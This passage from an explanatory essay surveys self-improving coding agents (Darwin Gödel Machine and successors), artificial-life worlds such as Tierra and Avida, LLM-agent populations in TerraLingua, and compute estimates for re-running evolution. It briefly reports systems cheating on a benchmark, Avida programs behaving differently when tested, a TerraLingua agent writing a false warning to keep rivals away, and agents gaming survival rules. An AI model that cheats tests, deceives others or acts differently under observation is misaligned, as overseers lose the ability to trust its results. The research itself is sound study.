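and its chance of becoming the parent at each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of problems and has four working children, one solves 40% and has none, and one solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.047, so their chances are 24%, 65% and 11%. The second-best agent is now the likeliest parent, and even the worst has a real chance. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw.

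A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a problem the parent failed to solve. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a colleague's request to a programmer. The parent makes the change to its own code, which produces the child. Because o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed problem, it could in principle have passed on answers, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and code changes.

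The team tested the system mainly on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each child first tries 10 problems, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. A child that solves over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive tries more, for a total of 200. The team also ran the system separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

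Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, no matter how badly it scores. The loop discards the others because they couldn't produce children of their own.

After 80 children, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of the problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a 50-problem sample and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The team removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered.

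| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain gaps of eight points or more.

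Most of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at improving themselves. The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points even when the starting agent made every edit, and self-improvement added the other 11. The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. It was 51.3% in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

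The version without an archive is the most informative because it had directed variation with hardly any selection. Each agent edited the latest working version, regardless of how well it performed. The score rose by three points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. A language model's edits may be far better than random ones, but here they produced little improvement without a way to select the good ones.

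*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested coding agents on developing other agents on their own and found similarly unreliable results. GPT-5.4's three attempts at building an agent for SWE-bench scored 50.0%, 16.8% and 6.8%. No model fully beat the baseline on that test, and some models other than GPT-5.4 cheated in a few attempts.

Keeping weak agents helped because improvement was not steady. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A search that always built on the current best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

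The inherited improvements were ordinary software engineering. One agent gained a tool for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text, whereas its ancestors had to overwrite whole files. Others began making several attempts at a problem and having a model pick the best. Such changes can also help when the agent runs on a different model. When the team switched the best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of problems, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model.

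The Polyglot agent, which evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, transferred less well to other models. With either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point. This looks like evidence that some of the improvements were specific to o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues count it as evidence that the improvements generalise.

An agent in this system could rewrite its prompts and tools but not the conditions of its reproduction. The underlying models, the diagnosis by o1, the tests, the number of rounds and the formula for choosing parents all stayed fixed. An agent could gain offspring only by scoring well, and each working child lowered its chance of being chosen as a parent again.

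### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula assumes that an agent that solves more problems will also have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, an earlier self-improving agent. Some mediocre agents had better descendants than some high-scoring ones.

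The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by the share of tests passed across its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and each of its two children passes 12 of 30. Together they pass 54 of 120, or 45%. Agent B passes only 24 of 60, but each of its two children passes 18 of 30, so its clade passes 60 of 120, or 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A.

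For each agent, the system draws a random number from a range around the clade's rate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide for clades with few tests, so little-known branches still have a chance of being picked. The system also separates testing from reproduction, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing and test an older agent instead.

The new measure correlated with descendants' success at 0.778 when agents with more test results were given more weight. Without that weighting, the correlation was 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. In a direct comparison with the same starting agent and 800 test attempts each, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the 60 problems, only two problems more than the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine (53.3%). SICA's best agent solved 50.0%.

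The difference in computing time was larger, at 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also ran its tests and edits in parallel more efficiently, so its choice of parents doesn't account for all of the difference.

A longer run on all 500 problems raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent scored 40.1% on unseen problems from a related collection, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent using the same model.

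### Learning from other lineages

In both of these systems, a discovery passes only from parent to child. If an agent on one branch invents a good testing tool, an agent on another branch has to invent it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents share what they have learned across branches. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes from unrelated neighbours.

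Each round has two parents. The outer loop ranks agents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. An agent's novelty measures how much the set of problems it solves differs from those of its most similar rivals. Each parent adds its past code changes to a shared pool, along with the log and result of a failed attempt at a problem. Each parent then reads the whole pool and produces one child by editing its own code.

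The best agent from Group-Evolving Agents solved 71.0% of SWE-bench, up from 20.0% at the start. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and total number of agents reached 56.7%. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The researchers gave both systems a stronger Claude model partway through, so the better model explains part of the rise from 20% but not the gap between the systems. Sharing also helped with repairs. Group-Evolving Agents needed an average of 1.4 rounds to fix a bug in an agent's framework, while the comparison system needed five.

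*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence used to make each edit. Earlier systems mostly based each edit on one agent's failure on one problem. The new system can also compare one agent's attempts at two problems, or attempts at the same problem by two agents from different lineages. If one agent succeeded and the other failed, the failing agent reads the log of the successful attempt and works out how to adapt the method to its own code. Unlike crossover in a genetic algorithm, this copies no code between the agents.

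Liu's team gives a simple model of why comparison should help. Suppose an agent fails a problem that requires eight abilities, one of which is faulty. If the editor picks an ability at random and can repair the faulty one with probability *s* when it picks it, its chance of success is *s*/8. Now suppose the agent fails a second problem that shares only two required abilities with the first. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those two abilities, so the editor's chance rises to *s*/2. But if the failures had different causes, the comparison could lead the editor to the wrong ability. The team's proof assumes a shared cause, so it can't show how often comparison helps in practice.

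The experiments are more persuasive. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, with no change to the weights. The same harness scored 96.9% with a DeepSeek model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also reports a score of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench problems. These scores are far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's original ones, but the models are newer and start from a much higher level, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the method is.

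Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, have a language model compare the whole population's attempts at a problem, instead of just a pair, before the parent is edited. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, they found that nine of 60 problems had been solved by at least one agent but not by the best one, so no single agent had all the skills present in the population.

On one problem, for example, 6 of 17 attempts succeeded and 10 submitted no answer. The comparison showed that giving agents more retries hadn't reliably helped, which led the editor to examine how an attempt ended. The parent's code let it finish without checking that it had produced an answer, so the editor added that check to the child. With the same models, starting agent and number of offspring, the new system scored 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot, beating Group-Evolving Agents by 3.2 and 5.9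 percentage points. On each benchmark, its weakest run also found a better agent than the strongest run of Group-Evolving Agents.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that o1 used to diagnose failures, and no agent could change it. The system also relied on agents getting better at editing themselves as they got better at coding. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would not get better at editing itself as a result.

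In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, all of which the agent can edit. The improving part can read the whole archive of earlier agents and their results, and is given the number of rounds remaining. A child agent inherits any changes to the improving part, so a lineage can accumulate better ways of making improvements.

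This made little difference on Polyglot, where the gains were comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The system did much better than earlier ones at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. Some agents built themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Agents that had evolved on those two tasks were still good at making improvements when the team set them to produce graders for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure they had inherited. All the tests were finite and fixed, and the team doesn't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without end.

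| System | What offspring inherit | What stays fixed during a run | What decides who has offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One short function | The language model and the test | The outer loop, using scores |
| AlphaEvolve | The parent's code and, optionally, evolved prompt instructions | The language models, the evaluation function and unmarked code | The database's sampling rule, using the user's scores |
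| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness, including prompts, tools and workflow | The weights, the diagnosis step, the tests and the number of rounds | A formula using score and number of working children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The harness | The weights, the tests and the number of test attempts | A random draw that favours successful clades |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The harness, with edits informed by both parents' experience | The tests and the number of rounds, while researchers switch the model on a schedule | A ranking by score and novelty |
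| Mendel Gödel Machine | The harness, with edits informed by other lineages | The weights, the tests and the computing budget | The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule |
| Yan and colleagues' system | The harness, with edits informed by the whole population | The weights, the tests and the number of rounds | The same rule as in their runs of Group-Evolving Agents |
| Hyperagents | The harness, including the improvement procedure and any memory system the agent has built | The weights, the tests and the number of rounds | A formula using score and number of working children |

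People wrote every rule in the last column, though researchers have begun to loosen some of the constraints. In preliminary experiments, the Hyperagents team let the system improve the rule for choosing parents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents. For instance, it evolves reviewers of scientific papers, which also score the work of evolving writers.

None of the self-editing agents in the table changes its model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version of their system could rewrite its own training program to produce a new model, but they left this out because training is expensive. AlphaEvolve has already had a more indirect effect of this kind, since one of its improvements for Google sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

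## Programs that copy themselves in simulated worlds

In every system described so far, an outer loop selects which candidates have offspring. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software, have long worked on programs that contain the instructions for copying themselves. The purest versions also have no fitness score, and the programs that leave the most copies become common.

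### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best known of these worlds. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) argued that selection by a programmer can never be as creative as natural selection, because the programmer has to decide in advance what counts as success. Programs that copied themselves could find ways to reproduce that nobody had thought of.

Tierra is a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program for it, 80 instructions long, which he called the ancestor. The ancestor finds the markers at its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a free block of memory of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. It then releases the copy as a separate program and starts again. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the real processor runs them all in short turns.

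After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs fill 80% of the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper removes programs to free space. It generally removes the oldest first, but it removes programs that make many errors sooner. The programs therefore compete for memory and processor time, and one that copies itself in fewer steps can leave more descendants before the reaper removes it.

Ray created variation by making the computer slightly unreliable. It usually flipped a random bit in memory once every 10,000 steps, and another bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. At those rates, roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contained a copying error. Some instructions also occasionally gave the wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

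Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it, so Ray designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. To jump to another piece of code, a program searches nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of giving an address. Programs can't overwrite each other, but they can read and run each other's code, which made parasites possible.

The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third bit of the first marker flips, the two markers become identical. The program then finds an end marker in the middle of its code, measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring has no copying routine, but it can find and run a neighbour's. Parasites like this typically appeared within the first few million steps, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour.

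| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Uses a neighbour's routine and can persist among resistant hosts |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Uses its own routine and takes over the processors of parasites that run it |
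| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when it is next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes over a processor as it passes from one to the other |

The hyperparasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine does not return control to the parasite. It replaces the parasite's record of its location and length with the hyperparasite's, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyperparasite from then on. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Social programs then evolved that relied on their neighbours to complete a jump in the code, and cheaters soon exploited them.

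Parasites also helped keep the population diverse. Ray started one population with 20 sizes of self-copying program and turned mutation off, and eight sizes survived. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

The programs also became more efficient. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest self-copying program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. None of this was useful outside Tierra, and Ray didn't expect it to be. He quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that set their own criteria for success might not serve human purposes.

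### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

In Avida, a later system in the same style, programs that perform certain logical operations receive extra processor time, so they reproduce faster. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution can produce an ability that depends on many parts working together.

The ability was a function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Given 1100 and 1010, for example, it outputs 1001. Avida's programs have only one logical instruction, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, while eight simpler functions require between one and four.

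The reward for a function doubled with each NAND it required. The simplest functions made a program run twice as fast, and EQU made it run 32 times as fast. Rewards were multiplied together, so a program that performed one function that doubled its speed and another that quadrupled it ran eight times as fast.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new code. The ancestor could not perform any of the functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest one. The populations evolved for about 16,000 generations under different rewards.

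| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and EQU would have required at least 16 mutations to the ancestor. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection did not favor programs that had only some of the pieces needed for EQU.

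No particular simpler function was essential, however. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each simpler function and for each pair of them, making 36 groups of ten populations, and at least one population in every group still evolved EQU. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance.

They also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, and 18 of the steps leading to it made the program worse. The mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that kept only improvements would have missed this route, as it would have missed the route to the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

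Avida falls somewhere between a genetic algorithm and Tierra. Its programs copy themselves and can gain offspring by copying more efficiently, but most of the reward comes from a list of tasks that people wrote. The list lets people steer evolution toward something useful, but programs can also evolve to exploit it. In another experiment, Avida programs evolved to behave differently when researchers were testing them.

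### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying could arise without such a program.

Researchers filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and most of the rest did nothing. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and split it back into two. The instructions could move and change bytes, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The system never added or removed programs, and it gave them no score.

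At first, the programs mostly scrambled each other. But in 40% of runs, a program that copied itself over its partner took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. From then on, Lewontin's conditions held. The copies varied and inherited their code, and those better at overwriting their partners left more descendants.

The team concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. The soup usually had a low rate of random mutation, but takeovers were about as common without it. Self-copiers present by chance at the start weren't the main cause either, since only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds.

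Two of these researchers and three others revised this account in July 2026 in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The original study detected a self-copier only after it had taken over. For the new study, they built a detector that tests each program directly, by running it with random partners and checking whether most of its bytes survive five rounds of copying. This let them compare the soup with a process in which programs never interact.

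| Process | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful data value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup was six times faster than completely random code at finding self-copiers, but much slower than random code with a better mix of bytes. People chose that mix, and the last version relied on knowing which value helps a program align with its partner, though making half the bytes instructions is a simple change. Small random mutations could also beat the soup, but only with a favourable mix of bytes. Interaction therefore isn't an especially powerful way to find self-copiers, but it is necessary for them to spread, because a program can't copy itself over another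 without interacting with it.

Older work makes this less surprising. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza, the pioneer of genetic programming, had already found self-copying programs by random search.

Self-copiers seem to arise much more easily in languages where they can be short. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself. Even a variant that allowed a 25-byte self-copier produced none in billions of program runs. When the team put a hand-written self-copier into either version, it often took over quickly, so the difficulty was in getting the first one to arise.

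### Selection by survival alone

Schmidgall and Hays wanted self-copying systems to learn tasks that people care about, such as playing video games and controlling robots, so they simplified the copying. Their agents are small neural networks that live in a row of cells. At each moment, the simulator may put a mutated copy of any agent in an empty neighbouring cell, so the agents don't have to evolve a way to reproduce. An agent that lives longer has more chances to leave offspring.

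In the first test, an agent had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart and died if the pole fell. The first 200 agents lasted around 100 time steps on average. Some time after the 300th, an agent appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled all 32 cells. Evolution then stopped, because no agent died and no cell was free for a new one.

In the video games, this kind of selection favored agents that stayed alive, even if they never won. An agent playing Pong died if its opponent scored, so the population evolved to hold the paddle in a spot where the opponent returned the ball to the same place forever. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game and the agent's life, so the successful agents shot every alien except one and then kept dodging it.

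To get more useful behaviour, Schmidgall and Hays made agents earn energy to stay alive. When Pong agents had to score regularly to survive, they found a position from which they scored without conceding a point. In the tank game BattleZone, agents that had to destroy enemies to survive reached a median score of 102,000. This was comparable to many of the best published results, though several were higher. Reaching it took about a day on a single processor core.

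The method worked less well when survival depended heavily on luck. In a walking task with random disturbances to the agents' movements, populations improved and then crashed, sometimes to extinction. A good walker could die early by accident, and almost all of its offspring had mutations. The populations became stable after Schmidgall and Hays changed the rules so that only 10% of offspring had mutations and offspring could go into any cell.

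These agents had no fitness score, but people still selected them for destroying tanks by making them starve if they didn't.

### Populations of language-model agents

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, puts agents based on a language model into a world with limited food. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They can move, send messages, give or steal energy, and write notes that stay on the grid after the writer dies. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or reaches 100 time steps. An agent with enough energy can use some of it to produce a child.

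The child inherits personality scores for traits such as openness and dominance, and each score has an even chance of mutating. The language model never changes, so selection can make the population bolder or more generous but can't make the model more intelligent.

However, the notes can accumulate knowledge. Agents read old notes, revise them and combine them into new ones, so the notes form lineages. In one run, early proposals to cooperate grew into a detailed plan for sharing energy. In another, agents wrote a "domination protocol" that called for central leadership, and then manifestos for freedom. One agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep others away according to its recorded reasoning.

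The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 time steps.

| Version | Average time steps before extinction or the end of the run | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| No guidance about motivation | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.70 |
| Longer memory only | 755 | 2.84 |
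| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents told to be creative wrote so much that they neglected to find food or reproduce. Populations lasted longest when agents couldn't read notes, so culture didn't help them survive, at least in this world. But the notes built on one another far more when agents could read them. In the standard version, the longest chain of notes, each based on an earlier one, averaged 175 links.

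*TerraLingua* presents this as open-ended cultural evolution. The long chains are good evidence that the agents built on earlier work, but the evidence of continuing novelty is weaker. Another language model scored each note for originality and gave most of them zero. Only 0.21% of the notes in the standard version fell into the highest category. The runs, of at most 3,000 steps, were also too short to show whether the notes would have kept developing.

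### Why these worlds stall

None of these worlds has produced anything close to human intelligence. Tierra's programs became very good at copying themselves and exploiting each other. Avida's programs learned to compare strings of bits, and Schmidgall and Hays's agents learned individual games and movements. The agents in TerraLingua can write manifestos, but that ability comes from a language model that people had already trained.

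Researchers disagree about how to define open-endedness, but many of these worlds clearly stop producing anything new. Taylor and colleagues report that digital worlds commonly produce an early burst of activity and then settle into a nearly stable state. They infer that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction aren't enough for open-ended evolution, and they recommend modelling energy, matter and the physical environment more realistically. *TerraLingua* similarly attributes the problem to the simplicity of earlier worlds, which left little for evolution to build on.

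The individual cases suggest a more specific explanation: selection favours an ability only while it helps a program leave more copies. In Tierra, the ability to solve an equation would be a disadvantage, because the extra instructions would take longer to copy. An Avida program that performs all nine functions gets no further reward for performing a tenth. The pole-balancing agents stopped evolving once they no longer died.

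Ray hoped that his programs would keep creating new challenges for one another, and for a while they did. But in his longest runs, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800. He never saw program length in those populations settle at a much higher level. Two populations died out soon after their dominant programs grew beyond 700 instructions, probably because he had left the mutation rate unchanged. At one error per 1,000 copied instructions, the 80-instruction ancestor averages 0.08 errors per copy, while a 1,000-instruction program averages one.

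Ray set that mutation rate, just as people set the rules and resources of all the other worlds, including how much memory or food there was, what could mutate and how long a run could last. Ray used a simulated computer partly because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Inside Tierra, a program can take over a neighbour's processor, but it can't get more than 60,000 instructions' worth of memory or turn off the reaper.

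## Open-ended search and the attempt to re-run evolution

Biological evolution went much further than any of these simulated worlds. It produced human intelligence with no designer or foresight, so, according to the feasibility argument, people can produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) set out the argument premise by premise in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and found two versions of it.

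The argument from problem difficulty is that if evolution, a blind process, could find a design for an intelligent mind, such designs can't be very rare or well hidden, so engineers will probably find one before long by whatever method they use. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air can fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

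According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection as our ancestors went through, and genetic algorithms will then produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence.

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers can match evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this has to come from outside biology. Much evidence of that kind has appeared since 2012. For example, Greenblatt judged in *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) that AI systems could often complete tasks that would take the best human experts many months, as long as the results were easy and cheap to check. Such direct evidence makes the argument from evolution less useful, just as Moravec's birds became less useful as evidence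 for mechanical flight once there were aeroplanes.

Those systems did not come from re-running evolution, so they do little to support the argument from evolutionary algorithms. That argument depends on how much computation a re-run would take.

### The computation needed

To estimate the computation needed to re-run evolution, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. Scoring the candidates is usually the part of evolutionary search that takes the most computation, and scoring an animal's intelligence probably means simulating its brain. They also counted only the last billion years, since nervous systems are younger than that. The chemistry of cells had already taken a very long time to evolve, but an engineer can skip that work and run the computer on grid electricity.

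About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and a further factor of ten covers the other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes between one arithmetic operation, in models that lump many neurons together, and 10¹⁰, in the most detailed ones. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did. So it needs at least

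10²⁵ neurons × 1 operation per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ operations per second

and at most about 10⁴⁴. (The paper gives the low end as 10³¹, but its own inputs yield 10³⁴.) A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total comes to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

Later estimates fall near the bottom of that range. Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which many forecasters have relied on, put the total at 10⁴¹. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft they describe as unpolished, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered at the efficiency of a human body. They propose the result, 2 × 10⁴⁰, as an upper bound. All three estimates assume that one can translate the work of a brain into a number of computer operations, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

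AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though there have probably been larger ones since. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. In April, Greenblatt guessed 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos, then lowered that to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that 10²⁷ is roughly what the long-run trend predicts.

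| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Nesov's estimate for a leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound for evolution | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra's estimate for evolution | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's range for evolution, from their inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

If the largest training run of 2026 used 10²⁷ operations, the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is 300 trillion times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, a pace that would close the gap in about 21 years. But the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 million today would in 21 years cost far more than the world's annual economic output.

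Hardware has improved faster than Shulman and Bostrom expected. They compared their figure with the fastest supercomputer of the time, which performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and thought that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The largest known data centre now has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, it is about 150,000 times as fast as that supercomputer, though at lower numerical precision, but still nearly seven trillion times too slow to reach their figure.

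The estimates could be far too high, because evolution was a wasteful way to get intelligence. Big brains use a lot of energy and take years to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much selection also went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid much of this, but they can't say whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

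The estimates could also be too low, because they leave out the world the animals lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt's list of criticisms includes an estimate that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ operations. That much realism is probably unnecessary, since a world designed to reward abstract reasoning could be much simpler than a savannah. To be feasible at the scale of today's largest runs, a re-run of evolution would need to cut the computation by at least 14 orders of magnitude, and no one knows how to work out whether that is possible.

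### Why human evolution may be weak evidence

Another objection to both versions of the feasibility argument is that evolution's success on Earth may not show that intelligence evolves easily, since anyone who can ask how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it has evolved. If intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as people on Earth do.

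Whether the objection works depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main positions with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. One of these people learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms, and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

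Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99%. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This favours tails by a hundred to one, which cancels the evidence from her room, so the probability of heads is 50%.

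The same reasoning applies to planets in place of rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, all evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that is common or rare, so the observation doesn't favor either possibility. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely relative to the alternative, because it implies that many times more observers. This rescues the feasibility argument, but it is hard to be comfortable with a rule that settles a biological question without biological evidence and outweighs almost any contrary evidence biologists could ever find.

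Abilities that evolved separately in other animals provide evidence that avoids the problem, because an observer is guaranteed to find intelligence among her own ancestors but not anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the use of tools. So did crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

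Getting from a worm to a crow therefore seems not to require extraordinary luck. But the worm already had neurons, which evolved only once, so the hard step could have come earlier. It could also have come later, because no other living species has human-level intelligence. Humans may be partly responsible for that, because they occupied the niche and helped eliminate the other hominids. An octopus might also think in a way that could never have evolved into anything like human thought. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the Self-Indication Assumption, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, though the evidence from animals rules out many of the ways it could have been hard.

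If evolution usually fails, a re-run might need many attempts, which would raise the computing estimates. One criticism in Ahuja and Schmidt's list would raise Cotra's figure by up to six orders of magnitude for this reason.

### Why ordinary evolutionary search stalls

More computing power wouldn't help much if the search got stuck, as ordinary genetic algorithms often do. Suppose the scoring in the five-bit example changes, so that a string gets one point for every zero, except that 11111 gets six points. Selection will usually fill the population with 00000, which scores five. Changing any one bit then lowers the score. If each bit flips with probability 0.1, only one copy in 100,000 will mutate directly from 00000 to 11111.

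Researchers call such a problem deceptive, because following the score leads away from the best answer. Real problems are often deceptive to some degree. The Avida lineage that evolved EQU got worse 18 times along the way. Once a population consists of near-copies of a single good candidate, crossover also produces little that is new.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, deals with deception by ignoring the goal. The loop describes what each candidate does, for example by recording where a robot ends up, and compares this with what the rest of the population and an archive of earlier candidates did. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

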